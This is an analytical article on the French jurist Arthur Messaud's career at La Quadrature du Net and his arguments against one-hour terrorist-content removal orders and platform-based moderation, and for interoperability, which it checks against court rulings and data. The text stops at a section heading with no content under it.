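# Arthur Messaud: legal work and public arguments at La Quadrature du Net

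## Messaud's career and La Quadrature du Net

Arthur Messaud is a French jurist who worked and spoke publicly for La Quadrature du Net (LQDN), an association that campaigns and litigates against online censorship and surveillance. His best-documented arguments concern orders to take content offline, the power of large platforms, and surveillance by the French state. He was on the association's staff at least twice, from about early 2013 to March 2014 and again from about 2017. The most recent dated evidence of him as one of its jurists is an article from July 2022.

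La Quadrature du Net publishes much of its work under its collective name, which makes it hard to tell Messaud's views from the association's. An unsigned brief or press release is only weak evidence of what he himself thought, even on subjects he worked on every day. Signed pieces can also be ambiguous. In a list of its texts on interoperability, the association credits an October 2018 article, "Some responsibilities for the Web giants?", to "Arthur", while it lists Laurent Chemla and Benjamin Bayart by their full names. "Arthur" is very probably Messaud.

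### How the association works

Half a dozen activists started LQDN as an informal collective in 2008. One of their first campaigns was against the Hadopi law, which introduced escalating warnings for internet subscribers whose connections had been used for illegal downloading. According to La Quadrature du Net's *About us*, the collective became a registered association in 2013 and opened to a wider membership in early 2018. It now has 21 members, who decide its strategy, and a small paid team that follows legislation, runs campaigns and handles communication. The budget is around 500,000 euros a year. Individual donations cover almost 60 percent of it and foundations most of the rest.

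The association places itself between the free-software movement and the older human rights organisations. Its partners in an observatory on digital freedoms include Amnesty International France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a union of magistrates and a union of avocats (lawyers admitted to a French bar). These alliances suit its work, much of which consists of legal argument addressed to people who make or apply the law.

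That activity begins with analysis. For example, La Quadrature du Net's *Activity Report 2025* (2026) describes preparations for interviews on how the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms, works in practice. The association planned to turn them into an analytical report by late 2026 or early 2027.

On 4 March 2025, La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) wrote to lobby the deputies on the National Assembly's law committee, who were about to examine a bill on drug trafficking. LQDN's *Note sur la proposition de loi* (2025) opposed the whole bill. It argued that the bill's surveillance measures infringed rights and freedoms, the founding principles of criminal procedure and the separation of powers, and reached well beyond the bill's declared subject.

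When lobbying fails, the association can take legal action, and where it does so depends on what it is challenging. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rules on government decrees and decisions. The Conseil constitutionnel can strike down a law as unconstitutional. A French court that has to apply an EU rule can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the rule means. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, receives complaints about the handling of personal data and can fine those who break the rules.

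The Conseil d'État gave its decision on the Hadopi system on 30 April 2026, some eighteen years after LQDN began its campaign against it. Under the current version of the system, Arcom, the French media and internet regulator, receives reports of illegal downloading from professional bodies or public authorities. It can then ask internet providers to match the IP addresses to subscribers' identities, and it can send warnings. At the third stage, the case goes to the public prosecutor. A decree of 5 March 2010 governs the data processing. According to the Conseil d'État, LQDN and three other organisations that oppose the scheme in principle brought the matter before it.

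A collective complaint by LQDN to the CNIL produced a quicker result. On 21 January 2019 the authority fined Google 50 million euros under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. According to the summary of the findings in *Pour une politique de souveraineté européenne du numérique* (Thieulin, 2019), Google gave users too little information to understand how extensive and intrusive its processing was, ticked consent boxes in advance, including the one for personalised advertising, and required users to accept its terms as a block. Thieulin credits the complaint to LQDN and names no individual behind it.

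During Messaud's first period on the staff, La Quadrature du Net stopped relying on one person, its co-founder Jérémie Zimmermann, to speak to journalists. In January 2014 La Quadrature du Net (2014) announced that Zimmermann would step down as coordinator and spokesperson after almost six years, and that the team would share the work of answering the press, as it had begun to do six months earlier. The association wanted the public to hear several styles and points of view, and it expected to respond faster to journalists and politicians. From then on, an employee with legal knowledge could speak publicly for the association as well as write its briefs.

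### Juriste and avocat

When an English-language newspaper calls Messaud a lawyer, the word may translate either *avocat*, a member of a bar, or *juriste*, a person trained in law who advises or analyses and need not belong to a bar. The description is therefore not evidence that he was ever an *avocat*.

The author note to *CJEU rulings v. French intelligence legislation* (Messaud and Levain, 14 May 2021) describes Noémie Levain as an avocate of the Paris bar who specialises in privacy and technology and helps with LQDN's strategic litigation. It mentions no bar membership for Messaud, describing him as working at the association on surveillance by states and by business, "trying to change the law before courts and parliaments".

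A jurist at LQDN follows bills, writes notes for deputies, helps build cases and explains them to the public. Messaud is called a "legal expert" on the association's English pages, a "juriste" in the French press, and an "analyste juridique et politique" (legal and political analyst) before an official body. These titles don't show whether the holder is an avocat. For example, the staff list now also calls Levain a "legal expert", although the 2021 note lists Levain at the Paris bar. It is not known which of the association's court filings Messaud drafted.

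### Two periods on the staff

Messaud has worked at LQDN twice. On 28 March 2014, La Quadrature du Net (2014) announced that he would leave at the end of the month, called him "a pivotal member of the operational team" and thanked him for his work. He had been on the team for more than a year, so he must have joined by March 2013, within months of the association's formal registration. The author note of May 2021 gives him four years at LQDN, evidently counting only from his return, which suggests he came back around 2017.

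The organisation Messaud left in 2014 was very small. At the start of that year, its operational team consisted of seven people besides Zimmermann, three of them interns. The farewell message gives Messaud no job title, and the evidence does not establish that he was LQDN's jurist in those years. Another employee, Miriam Artino, coordinated its legal and political analysis from April 2013. La Quadrature du Net (2015) reported that Artino had left at the end of March 2015 and that Agnès de Cornulier had taken over the work. Messaud was not part of those staff changes, and his occupation between April 2014 and about 2017 is undocumented.

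An old, undated staff list, La Quadrature du Net's *Who are we?*, helps date Messaud's return a little more firmly. It lists him as "legal expert" in a team of five, the only one with a legal title. The list must come from his second period there, because it describes Yoann Spicher as a former campaign manager now writing a doctoral thesis, and Spicher left for the thesis in the autumn of 2014, months after Messaud had left. It also lists Benjamin Bayart and Félix Tréguer as co-presidents, the title under which both signed the association's report on 2017.

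In La Quadrature du Net's *Rapport moral pour l'année 2017*, Bayart and Tréguer looked back on the copyright battles of 2009 to 2012, when the issues were simple, the opponents clumsy and the public easy to mobilise. By 2017, they wrote, LQDN mobilised fewer people and frightened those in power less, yet outsiders valued its expertise and sometimes gave it more weight than in its supposedly glorious past. They warned that an association that officials like to consult may come to care more about reaching a compromise than about what the compromise contains. This was the two presidents' own impression, and they offered no measure of influence. If they were right, Messaud came back when the kind of legal expertise he supplied had become one of the association's main assets.

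From 2018 his public appearances are easier to date. In October 2018 he spoke at a hearing of an official advisory body. In 2019 he gave a talk at the digital-culture festival Pas Sage en Seine (PSES), appeared on the public radio station France Culture, and gave interviews on content removal. The article with Levain followed in May 2021. The July 2022 article, on content removal and platforms, still gives his profession as juriste.

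### The hearing on European digital sovereignty

The advisory body was the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an assembly in which trade unions, employers, associations and other groups give opinions on public policy. In September 2018 it began work on European "digital sovereignty", roughly Europe's ability to set and enforce its own rules in a market that American companies dominate. Benoît Thieulin was the rapporteur. The calendar of hearings published with Thieulin's opinion lists Messaud and a colleague, Martin Drago, for 2 October, both as legal and political analysts for LQDN.

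The week before they appeared, the CESE had heard executives of the French search engine Qwant and the hosting company OVH. It later heard a member of the European Parliament, a trade union official, the head of the French telecoms regulator and the director of the state's digital services, among others. LQDN was the only organisation on the calendar that mainly campaigns for digital rights.

The details of what Messaud told the council are not known. Two days after the hearing, the council (CESE) posted a short interview with him online, titled *Arthur Messaud (La quadrature du net)* (2018). The accompanying text gives his title and the subject of the inquiry but none of his answers, and no transcript of the interview or the hearing appears to be public.

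The opinion itself is poor evidence of what Messaud told the council. The CESE adopted it on 13 March 2019 by 147 votes to none, with 13 abstentions. Parts of it resemble positions LQDN held at the time. Thieulin argues that the EU must make platforms and data brokers respect valid and informed consent, as the GDPR requires. He also wants it to impose net neutrality, the principle that network operators may not favour, slow or block traffic according to its source, destination or content. Other parts, such as the call to support European companies and invest in artificial intelligence and blockchain, are industrial policy, which a digital-rights group had no particular reason to promote. Several witnesses could have argued for consent and net neutrality, and many people outside the hearings already supported them. The resemblance therefore does not show that Messaud persuaded the council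 of anything, or even that he raised these points at his hearing.

### Legal training and the years after 2022

The association's staff announcements, the CESE's description and the 2021 author note do not list a degree, university or field of specialism for Messaud. LQDN did publish such details about other people, introducing Jean Cattan, a member of its strategic council, as the holder of a doctorate in public law and mentioning de Cornulier's studies in history, European affairs and IT law. The word *juriste* implies that Messaud has some legal training, but it does not indicate how much or what kind.

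There is also no dated trace of his work for LQDN after July 2022. Other jurists have since spoken publicly for the association. Bastien Le Querrec represented it before an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale in the 2025–26 parliamentary session. When the discussion turned to the European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital rules, the association's position was that the EU should enforce its existing rules more strongly. Le Querrec's appearance does not prove that Messaud had left, because the association had already sent two analysts to the CESE in 2018 and had shared out its public speaking long before that.

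La Quadrature du Net's current staff list is better evidence. It names eight people on the operational team, with Le Querrec and Levain as the legal experts, and does not include Messaud. The same page links to the accounts for 2025, so he had very probably left the paid staff by 2026. He may still be a member of the association, which states that its published list of members is incomplete. Drago, who appeared with him before the CESE as an analyst, is now on that list and no longer on the team. When Messaud left and what he has done since are unknown.

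## Orders to remove online content within an hour

Messaud argued most fully against administrative removal orders in July 2022, in the magazine of the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. These orders let a government authority require a website or its host to take content offline without a judge's prior decision. Messaud (2022), in *Plateformes, réseaux sociaux*, traced the power from a French law of 2014, which gives 24 hours to comply, to an EU regulation of 2021, which gives one hour. Both are still in force, and the French police use both.

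### How an order works

Under the antiterrorism law of 13 November 2014, a police unit now called the Office anti-cybercriminalité (OFAC) looks for child sexual abuse material and for content that glorifies terrorism or directly incites it. When OFAC finds such a page, it tells the publisher and the host (the service that stores the page) to remove it. If the page is still up 24 hours later, OFAC can order internet providers to block the site and can have search engines stop listing it. Providers and search engines that refuse face criminal penalties.

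OFAC must also send each request to an official reviewer at the regulator Arcom. The reviewer can recommend that OFAC withdraw a request, and can go to an administrative court if OFAC does not. Pécaut-Rivolier and Rapone, the reviewer and deputy for 2024, insist in *Rapport d'activité de la personnalité qualifiée* that the system must remain an exception to ordinary law, because they review requests only after the content has been removed.

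The Terrorist Content Regulation, which has applied since 7 June 2022, shortens the deadline and adds formalities, which the Conseil d'État's *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2025) describes. Except in an emergency, an authority that has never sent a host an order must explain the procedure and deadlines to it at least 12 hours before sending the first one. The order must state the type of terrorist content and give detailed reasons. The host then has one hour from receipt to remove the content or block access to it throughout the EU. The hour does not start while force majeure or an obvious error in the order prevents the host from complying. In France, OFAC issues these orders too, and a host that misses the deadline commits a criminal offence. The regulation provides for fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover for systematic failures.

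A court can review the order only after it is issued. The host, the person who posted the content and the Arcom reviewer each have 48 hours to challenge it before an administrative tribunal, where a single judge has 72 hours to rule. The parties then have ten days to appeal, and the appeal court has a month to rule. If the host is based in another member state, the authority there can also review the order and has 72 hours to decide. The order loses its effect if that authority finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights.

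### Messaud's argument and the Indymedia case

Messaud thinks the offences in France's press law of 1881, such as defamation, threats and incitement to hatred, are in theory flexible enough to apply to online speech, but the volume of posts makes them difficult to enforce. Parliament wrote the law when publishing was expensive and few people could do it, and the state could hardly hire enough judges to examine every insult that people now post in a day.

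Messaud argues that for the most serious offences, the state responded by bypassing the judge. Under the 2014 law, the government itself decides that a publication is terrorist and then enforces that decision. He believes this combines executive and judicial power, in direct violation of the rule of law. He adds that, according to classical political theory, a government with both powers will abuse them.

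His example is from 2017, when the government invoked the fight against terrorism to demand that two collaborative publishing sites, Indymedia Nantes and Indymedia Grenoble, remove four texts. The writers claimed responsibility for setting fire to police vehicles for political ends. Almost a year and a half later, in early 2019, an administrative court held that the police had abused their power.

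The case supports part of the argument well. A host had 24 hours to obey, while the correction took about eighteen months, by which time a political text has lost most of its readers. But the safeguard also worked. The government did decide first and alone, but the same law had created an official reviewer, who at that time belonged to the CNIL and could take the government to court. Messaud cites a press report in a footnote that credits the reviewer with the victory, but he does not mention the reviewer in his main text.

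One case also can't show how often abuse happens. The reviewer checked 32,739 requests to remove terrorist content in 2017, the highest number in the ten years on record. The small number of known errors is less reassuring because the reviewers have little time to look for them. In 2024 they checked 87,142 removal requests of all kinds in 40 sessions. Even if every session had lasted the permitted maximum of three hours, they would have had about five seconds for each request. Most of the requests concerned child sexual abuse material, and many were for copies of the same file, which take little thought. Terrorist content is harder to assess because the reviewers generally have to study the context to work out what the person who posted it intended.

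A later dispute closely resembles the Indymedia case. In October 2023 OFAC asked for the removal of pictures from an online shop that sold T-shirts, caps and mugs with the slogan "Action Directe", the name of a defunct French armed group. The reviewer considered the request a disproportionate restriction of free expression and recommended that OFAC withdraw it. The interior ministry did not act on the recommendation, and the reviewer went to court on 6 February 2024. The case was still pending when Pécaut-Rivolier and Rapone reported on the year 2024.

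The procedure caused part of the delay. If OFAC did not answer a recommendation, the reviewer had to wait two months before suing, and the tribunal then had no deadline. Parliament changed this in April 2025, after Messaud wrote, in the drug-trafficking law that LQDN had opposed as a bill. The reviewer can now challenge a 24-hour terrorism request directly, under the same 48-hour and 72-hour limits that apply to the European orders. The law also extended removal requests to online drug sales, a year after Parliament had added images of torture on a trial basis.

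### The Avia law and the constitution

The Avia law of 2020 contained two deadlines. The bill that went to the Sénat in July 2019 required platforms to remove manifestly illegal hate content within 24 hours of a user's notice. In January 2020 the government added a one-hour deadline for hosts that received an official order to remove terrorist or child sexual abuse content.

LQDN campaigned against the bill from an early stage. In a brief dated 17 June 2019, *PPL Avia, refusez les mesures inutiles et dangereuses*, it asked deputies to delete the article with the 24-hour rule, which it said would miss its aim and increase the risk of political censorship. Messaud discussed the bill on France Culture soon afterwards. *Interopérabilité*, a list of pages kept by the French free-software association April, has an entry for the interview dated 9 July 2019. The one-hour clause was not yet in the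 bill, so he cannot have been commenting on it.

He had already discussed the main criticisms of the European version, the Terrorist Content Regulation, in a podcast on 16 April 2019, the day before the European Parliament was due to give its position (La Quadrature du Net, 2019). The accompanying text does not list the criticisms he made, so the 2022 article remains the best evidence of his reasoning.

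After Parliament passed the Avia law, LQDN and the internet provider Franciliens.net wrote to the Conseil constitutionnel to oppose it. Le Querrec and Pitrolo (2020), not Messaud, signed the submission, *Contribution extérieure des associations La Quadrature du Net et Franciliens.net*. The Conseil struck down both deadlines on 18 June 2020. It objected to the one-hour rule on grounds close to Messaud's own: the administration alone decided what was illegal, and a host could not get a ruling from a judge before it had to comply or risk a year in prison and a fine of 250,000 euros.

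In his account, the government then refused to accept defeat and "got around" the constitution by having the EU adopt the same provision in 2021. The dates do not support this. The European Commission proposed the regulation, including the one-hour deadline, on 12 September 2018, sixteen months before the clause entered the Avia bill and twenty-one months before the ruling. If either text was based on the other, the French clause was based on the European draft.

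A weaker claim is better supported, that the EU regulation got around the Conseil constitutionnel's 2020 decision. France had a seat in the Council that adopted the regulation, which gave French police a power very like the one the Conseil constitutionnel had just refused them. Making the rule at EU level also mattered legally, because the Conseil constitutionnel reviews a law less strictly when the law only carries out a binding EU rule. On 13 August 2022, a few weeks after Messaud's article came out, it ruled on the French law that adapts national procedure to the regulation, and left the one-hour orders in place. Messaud gives no evidence that the French government used the EU route to get around the 2020 decision.

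### Small hosts and automated filtering

A removal order concerns a particular item, so a host can obey it without filtering anything. But the host must be available at any hour, which is hard for a small one. A forum that volunteers run in their spare time may have nobody awake when the order arrives. In a footnote, Messaud cites the one-hour rule as an example of laws modelled on how giant platforms work, which the smallest platforms cannot obey. A large company can build a system to handle the orders. According to X's *TERREG Report 2025*, the platform uses partly automated tools to handle them, and it withheld three accounts and twelve posts in response to orders that year.

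An authority can classify a host as "exposed to terrorist content" if, for instance, the host has received two final removal orders within twelve months. The host must then take "specific measures" against such content and, as La Quadrature du Net (2023) pointed out in its brief against the French decree, write provisions against it into its terms of service. To avoid receiving orders at all, a cautious host may prefer to filter uploads, deleting anything doubtful before an authority sees it. Software does this more cheaply than staff, though it may also remove lawful content.

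The Commission's 2018 draft would have openly pushed hosts towards filters. The Commission asked them to take "proactive measures" and mentioned automated tools for detecting terrorist content and stopping people from uploading it again. An authority that was not satisfied could have imposed its own measures. In a legal opinion for the European Parliament, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) identified risks to fundamental rights in the draft and suggested more safeguards.

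The critics won substantial changes to the law's wording between 2018 and 2021, and the final text is milder. The host chooses its specific measures, even when an authority has told it to do more. The authority cannot require automated tools or impose a general duty to monitor what users post.

The regulation may still give hosts an incentive to filter. A January 2026 FRA report drew on interviews with 62 experts, including officials who apply the regulation and staff of hosting companies. It found that small hosts in particular are likely to defer completely to the authority's judgment, and that the prospect of being labelled "exposed" can lead hosts to remove lawful content in advance. Hosts that already have the label may turn to more intrusive tools. The interviews make the worry of LQDN and other critics credible, but FRA does not present them as representative, and they cannot show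 how many hosts have installed filters because of the regulation.

### The case for speed and the record so far

The argument for a short deadline is that terrorist material does much of its harm soon after publication. In March 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, murdered 51 people and streamed the attack live on Facebook. An order that has to wait for a court hearing is of little use against such a recording, because people can copy it before the hearing takes place. Pécaut-Rivolier and Rapone add that wide circulation can help to indoctrinate people and move them to commit attacks themselves. FRA's interviewees agreed that some content has to come down quickly, though some doubted that everything the regulation covers is equally urgent.

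Two years after the regulation took effect, the evidence that it was achieving its purpose consisted mostly of statements by those involved. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) concluded that the regulation had helped to limit the spread of terrorist content. The report relied on information from member states, Europol and the hosting services.

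The one-hour rule that Messaud attacked accounts for a small share of French removals, and most of the rest go through the older 24-hour system under the law of 2014. OFAC issued 159 one-hour orders in 2024, all to hosts outside France. The hosts complied with every order, three quarters of them in time, and nobody appealed. In the same year the reviewers checked 6,191 terrorism requests under the 24-hour system. They had checked 22,924 in 2023, a year they call exceptional because of the Hamas attacks of 7 October and their aftermath.

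In Germany the federal criminal police (BKA) issued 245 one-hour orders in 2025, down from 482 in 2024. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall to hosts increasingly removing content after an informal request, known as a referral. heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports 29,792 such requests in 2025, up from 7,240 in 2023, though these can also concern other crimes. Hosts complied with more than nine in ten. Referrals are voluntary and carry none of the regulation's safeguards, but interviewees told FRA that some hosts comply without a real assessment because they expect a binding order to follow. On this evidence, the number of formal orders understates how much content hosts remove at the request of the police.

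The German figures are also a reason for caution about the French record of no appeals. The BKA received objections to six of its 245 orders, and all six succeeded. Six is too few to estimate an error rate, and people presumably object when they have a strong case. But the successful objections show that some orders were wrong, and a host's failure to object does not prove that an order was right.

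Counts for the whole EU are less reliable. Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online, Member States have issued 349 removal orders* (2024) gives the Commission's total from June 2022 to the end of 2023. The French reviewers found 761 orders for 2023 alone and 2,227 for 2024 on the European platform that centralises them. LQDN and its partners noted that German authorities had issued 249 of the 349 after 7 October 2023, and took this as a sign that some states may use the regulation to suppress political expression, in particular support for Palestinian rights. The number is equally consistent with a real surge in terrorist propaganda, and only the content of the orders could show which explanation is right. FRA provides better support for a concern about bias. It found that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while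 far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

### The challenge to the French decree

A decree of 3 June 2023 implemented the regulation in France by naming the police unit that issues orders and setting out the court procedure. LQDN and five other organisations asked the Conseil d'État to annul it. Wikimedia France's *Une coalition de 6 organisations attaque en justice le dangereux règlement* (2023) lists the others as Access Now, ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, European Digital Rights and Wikimedia France itself. The organisations ultimately wanted the regulation itself declared invalid, which a French court cannot do, so they asked the judges to refer the question to the CJEU. No known evidence connects Messaud with the case.

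The organisations argued that the one-hour deadline makes it impossible to reach a judge in time, that the definition of terrorist content leaves the police too much discretion, and that hosts exposed to such content would end up analysing everything their users publish. On 16 June 2025 the Conseil d'État rejected the whole claim. It agreed that nobody can in practice get an order suspended within the hour, but considered this proportionate because the danger is immediate and a court can review the order afterwards. It found the definition precise enough, noting that it excludes journalism, research, art and controversial opinions in public debate. On filtering, it relied on the regulation's statement that the specific measures required of exposed hosts involve no general duty to monitor.

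On the central point of Messaud's argument, the Conseil d'État held that neither the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights nor the European Convention on Human Rights requires the authority that issues the orders to be independent of the government. It accepted that the government may decide first, as long as a court can correct the decision later. In 2020, the Conseil constitutionnel had struck down the French rule partly because no judge could rule within the hour. The Conseil d'État did not find this decisive, but it was applying European law to a text with more safeguards.

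The Conseil d'État also declined to consult the CJEU because it found that the objections raised no serious difficulty. In La Quadrature du Net's *French Administrative Supreme Court illegitimately buries the debate over internet censorship law*, the six organisations accused the court of taking over a question that belongs to the CJEU. Only the CJEU can declare a regulation invalid, but the Conseil d'État had upheld this one. The organisations and the court disagree over whether a court of last resort should settle such objections alone when they concern the rights of people in every member state. Without a referral, the CJEU could not rule on the one-hour deadline in this case, and the organisations said they would look for another case that could bring it there. EU lawmakers could also change the rules. The Commission announced on 26 February that it would conclude its evaluation of the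 regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026).

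## Large platforms, automated moderation and the alternative of interoperability

Removal orders deal only with the gravest offences. In the same July 2022 article, Messaud argued that the French state left platform companies to police the much larger number of insults, threats and cases of harassment online. He thought they were incapable of this. He wanted smaller communities that moderate themselves, and a law forcing the large platforms to connect with them.

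### From advertising to conflict

Messaud's account starts with Myspace, the first social network to succeed worldwide, which reached 100 million accounts in 2006. That year a 13-year-old girl killed herself after being bullied on the site, in one of the first widely reported cases of online bullying. Facebook overtook Myspace two years later. Messaud says it did so by promising to protect its users, and that it built more and more software to detect suicidal behaviour, harassment, hate, violent videos and images of child abuse.

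He believes these efforts won over the French government, which in 2019 presented Facebook as the example for everyone. He cites an article by LQDN itself for this. The Avia bill came a few months later. After the Conseil constitutionnel struck most of it down, Parliament put the parts modelled on Facebook into the "separatism" law of August 2021. Messaud saw the same approach in the DSA, which EU negotiators had just agreed on.

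Messaud thinks the platforms fail because of how they earn their money. He says advertising provides 98 percent of Facebook's revenue and 81 percent of Google's. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so its software promotes whatever holds their attention. Messaud thinks aggressive, shocking and conspiratorial material does this best. He adds that on Twitter, writing short messages and quoting other people's posts encourage quarrels and make them hard to calm.

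Facebook could never hire enough moderators to repair the damage for the two billion users it claims, and Messaud says its automated tools have proved ineffective. Users who dislike the result can't easily punish the company by leaving, since they would lose touch with the people they know there. The company is therefore free to impose its own morality. Messaud cites its rules against showing breasts and menstruation, its limits on LGBTQ+ content for teenagers, and its refusal to allow anonymity.

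He concludes that the new laws require nothing significant of Facebook and Google but impose the two companies' existing practices on everyone else, including small services that cannot comply.

### The evidence about recommendations

People on both sides of the Avia debate accepted that advertising gives platforms a reason to tolerate hate. Messaud quotes Avia's complaint about a "perverse link" between hateful speech and advertising. According to a government-commissioned report that Avia co-wrote, one person posting extreme remarks can provoke fifty or a hundred others to respond. This agreement makes the incentive plausible but does not show how much hate it produces.

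Messaud's main number is weaker because it is a company's own figure, repeated without a source. He writes that, according to YouTube, its algorithm recommends 70 percent of the videos people watch there. His next footnote cites a 2018 magazine interview with Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, but for a different claim, that startling videos keep people watching.

Even if it is correct, it shows only that YouTube influences most viewing, and the recommended videos could be harmless ones, such as cooking lessons. Messaud relies on "various empirical studies", which he does not name, to show that the algorithm favours hostile videos. He says only that such videos "seem" to be the ones people watch longest.

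### The Christchurch video

Messaud's evidence against automated moderation is a footnote about the Christchurch attack, in which he writes that Facebook failed for more than 24 hours to detect 300,000 copies of the gunman's video. He cites *Update on New Zealand*, a statement by the Facebook lawyer Sonderby (2019), but it reports that Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload.

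The 300,000 are the copies that Facebook removed after people had posted them, a figure that Rosen (2019), a Facebook vice-president, gives directly in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. They made up about 20 percent of the total, and Facebook stopped the other 80 percent at upload. It removed all 300,000 within the first 24 hours, so Messaud's "more than 24 hours" is wrong.

The company's figures are also incomplete. They include only the copies Facebook found, and they do not show how long the 300,000 stayed online, how many people watched them, or whether software or users spotted them. Letting through 300,000 copies of a mass murder video in a day is also an important failure, even if the system caught four times as many.

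Facebook's handling of the original broadcast supports Messaud's argument better. Its software did not flag the attack, and no viewer reported it while it was live. The first report came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video after the New Zealand police got in touch, by which time people had viewed it about 4,000 times. Rosen explained that the detection software had to learn from thousands of examples, but attacks like this one are rare. Rosen also said that if the system flagged thousands of harmless video-game streams as well, reviewers could miss a real attack.

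Recognising a copy of a known video is easier than judging a new one. Facebook recognised copies fairly well, even though people edited the video, filmed it from their screens and produced more than 800 visibly different versions. Some of these got past the image matching, so Facebook began comparing soundtracks to catch them. It failed completely at judging the video when it was new. Messaud's word "ineffective" fits that failure but is too strong for Facebook's recognition of copies.

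The example is also old, and current general-purpose AI models can often classify a text or an image from a written description of what to look for, without thousands of examples. Better software would weaken Messaud's point about the tools but not his point about advertising, because a company can detect hostile posts accurately and still profit from those that break no rule.

### What the DSA has changed

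Testing Messaud's verdict today would require knowing how much illegal content the software misses and how much lawful content it removes. The DSA makes very large services publish assessments of the risks they create, and a French research programme studied these assessments between 2024 and 2026. According to the Chaire sur la modération des contenus' *Œuvrer pour une modération au service du débat public* (2026), they are very long, opaque, self-promoting and hard to compare. The researchers asked for a common structure, more of the underlying data and an explanation of the methods. Until companies supply these, the assessments are a poor basis for judging whether automated moderation has improved since 2022.

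The same researchers nevertheless defend the DSA, saying it gives users substantial safeguards, including ways to contest a platform's arbitrary decisions. This answers part of Messaud's complaint that platforms impose their rules by fiat. The law also lets people choose a feed that is not based on profiling. That right targets the personalised selection of posts, which Messaud blames, so his description of the DSA as a copy of existing practice is too sweeping.

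Enforcement has been slow. In April 2025 digital-rights groups complained that Meta, which owns Facebook, was making the other feed hard to choose. The Irish regulator announced an investigation more than a year later, on 5 May 2026, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026). CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 enforcement actions under the DSA between May and the autumn of 2025, most of them about protecting minors. In May 2026 the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu 200 million euros after criticising its risk assessment as imprecise. These cases show that the law can impose substantial costs on large companies, but not that users now see less hate.

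Messaud's claim about small services is also too broad. The duty to publish risk assessments applies to very large services, and the Avia law's 24-hour rule was meant for the biggest platforms, so neither would have burdened a forum run by volunteers. The one-hour deadline, his example of a rule that does burden such forums, comes from the separate Terrorist Content Regulation.

### Small communities and a common protocol

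Messaud considers Wikipedia the best proof that people can moderate themselves. He credits its relative calm to democratic rules and to volunteers who give it more time than any state or company could pay for. He says it has two billion visitors a month, but the statistics he links to are counts of devices, and one person may use several. Wikipedia is also unusual because its contributors are writing an encyclopedia together and can settle many disputes by asking for a source, whereas people on a social network have no common task.

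Social networks can spread moderation across many communities if their servers share a protocol, a set of technical rules for exchanging messages. Messaud's example is ActivityPub, which the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, published in 2018. A person with an account on one server can follow someone on another. The followed person's server sends their posts to the follower's server, and replies are sent back the same way. Thousands of platforms, including the social network Mastodon, form a network called the Fediverse, which has no central management.

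Each server sets its own rules and decides which others to connect with. Messaud writes that one server can be a refuge where an oppressed group organises in peace, while another can be a place for open argument. Users choose the kind of server they want and can still talk to people on other servers.

But they cannot talk to their friends on Facebook unless Facebook opens its own system. La Quadrature du Net's *Open letter demanding the interoperability of the big online platforms* called for a law requiring this. About 70 other organisations also signed it, including internet providers, hosting services and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The letter asks that anyone be able to read on one service what their contacts publish on another, and reply as if they had an account there.

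La Quadrature du Net's *Proposition pour assurer l'interopérabilité des grandes plateformes en ligne* (2019) turned the demand for interoperability into a draft article of law. The article would let users of a large platform exchange information with people outside it in the same way, and just as simply, as they do with each other. In June 2019, La Quadrature du Net urged deputies to replace the Avia bill's 24-hour rule with an interoperability duty.

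These are collective texts, and Messaud's share in writing them is not documented. He cites the open letter in his 2022 article. His 2019 talk at the Pas Sage en Seine festival, "Moins de libertés, moins de fun" ("Less freedom, less fun"), appears on April's list of pages about interoperability, so he probably discussed the subject in the talk.

### Objections to the remedy

Avia opposed the idea in Parliament. In *La loi « Avia », risquée pour la liberté d'expression*, the journalist Rees (2020) reports that she compared it to telling a woman who meets sexism in one neighbourhood to take another street. Avia said the place should change, not the woman's route. Supporters of a later amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, stressed that victims of hateful content could move to another platform and keep their contacts. That makes leaving easier, but it does not answer Avia's objection,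 because the original platform may be just as hostile to those who stay.

A small server that exchanges posts with Facebook can also receive abuse from Facebook's users. Its volunteers can block individual accounts, which takes time, or cut the connection, in which case their members lose the contacts that interoperability was supposed to save. Messaud values each community's freedom to disconnect and also wants the law to keep people in touch, but he does not explain what should happen when the two conflict.

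Moderating some content also requires central resources. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook shared more than 800 versions of the video with other companies through a common database. A network of thousands of servers would need a similar database, or each server would have to recognise the copies itself.

The legislative drafts also left much unresolved. "In the same way" is a hard requirement to meet when one service offers short text posts and another long videos. The amendment that Rees describes, which drew heavily on LQDN's proposals, required technical standards that were documented, stable and up to date, but did not specify who would choose them. After Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, in 2023, another text published by the Assemblée nationale warned that the giants would impose their own technical choices on everyone unless a regulator decided. If they did, an interoperability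 law could strengthen the companies it was meant to weaken.

EU law imposes no such duty on social networks. The European Parliament wanted one in the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the market power of large platforms, but negotiators removed it and kept a duty only for private messaging. Messaud says that the French government opposed interoperability both in the Avia debate and in the negotiations on the DSA. He cites a parliamentary record for the Avia debate but no source for the DSA negotiations.

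The association still wants large platforms to be required to interoperate. Le Querrec defended this duty before the parliamentary inquiry in March 2026, comparing it to email, where people with different providers can write to each other. He gave the example of a student in a new city who joins a WhatsApp group because the other students are already in it, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026). LDH's *D'autres réseaux sociaux sont possibles* (2025) cites Mastodon and Bluesky as proof that the alternative is cheap and within reach. They prove that the technology works, but it is unknown whether most people would move if they could keep their contacts, since no large platform has had to let them.

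### The complaints against five companies

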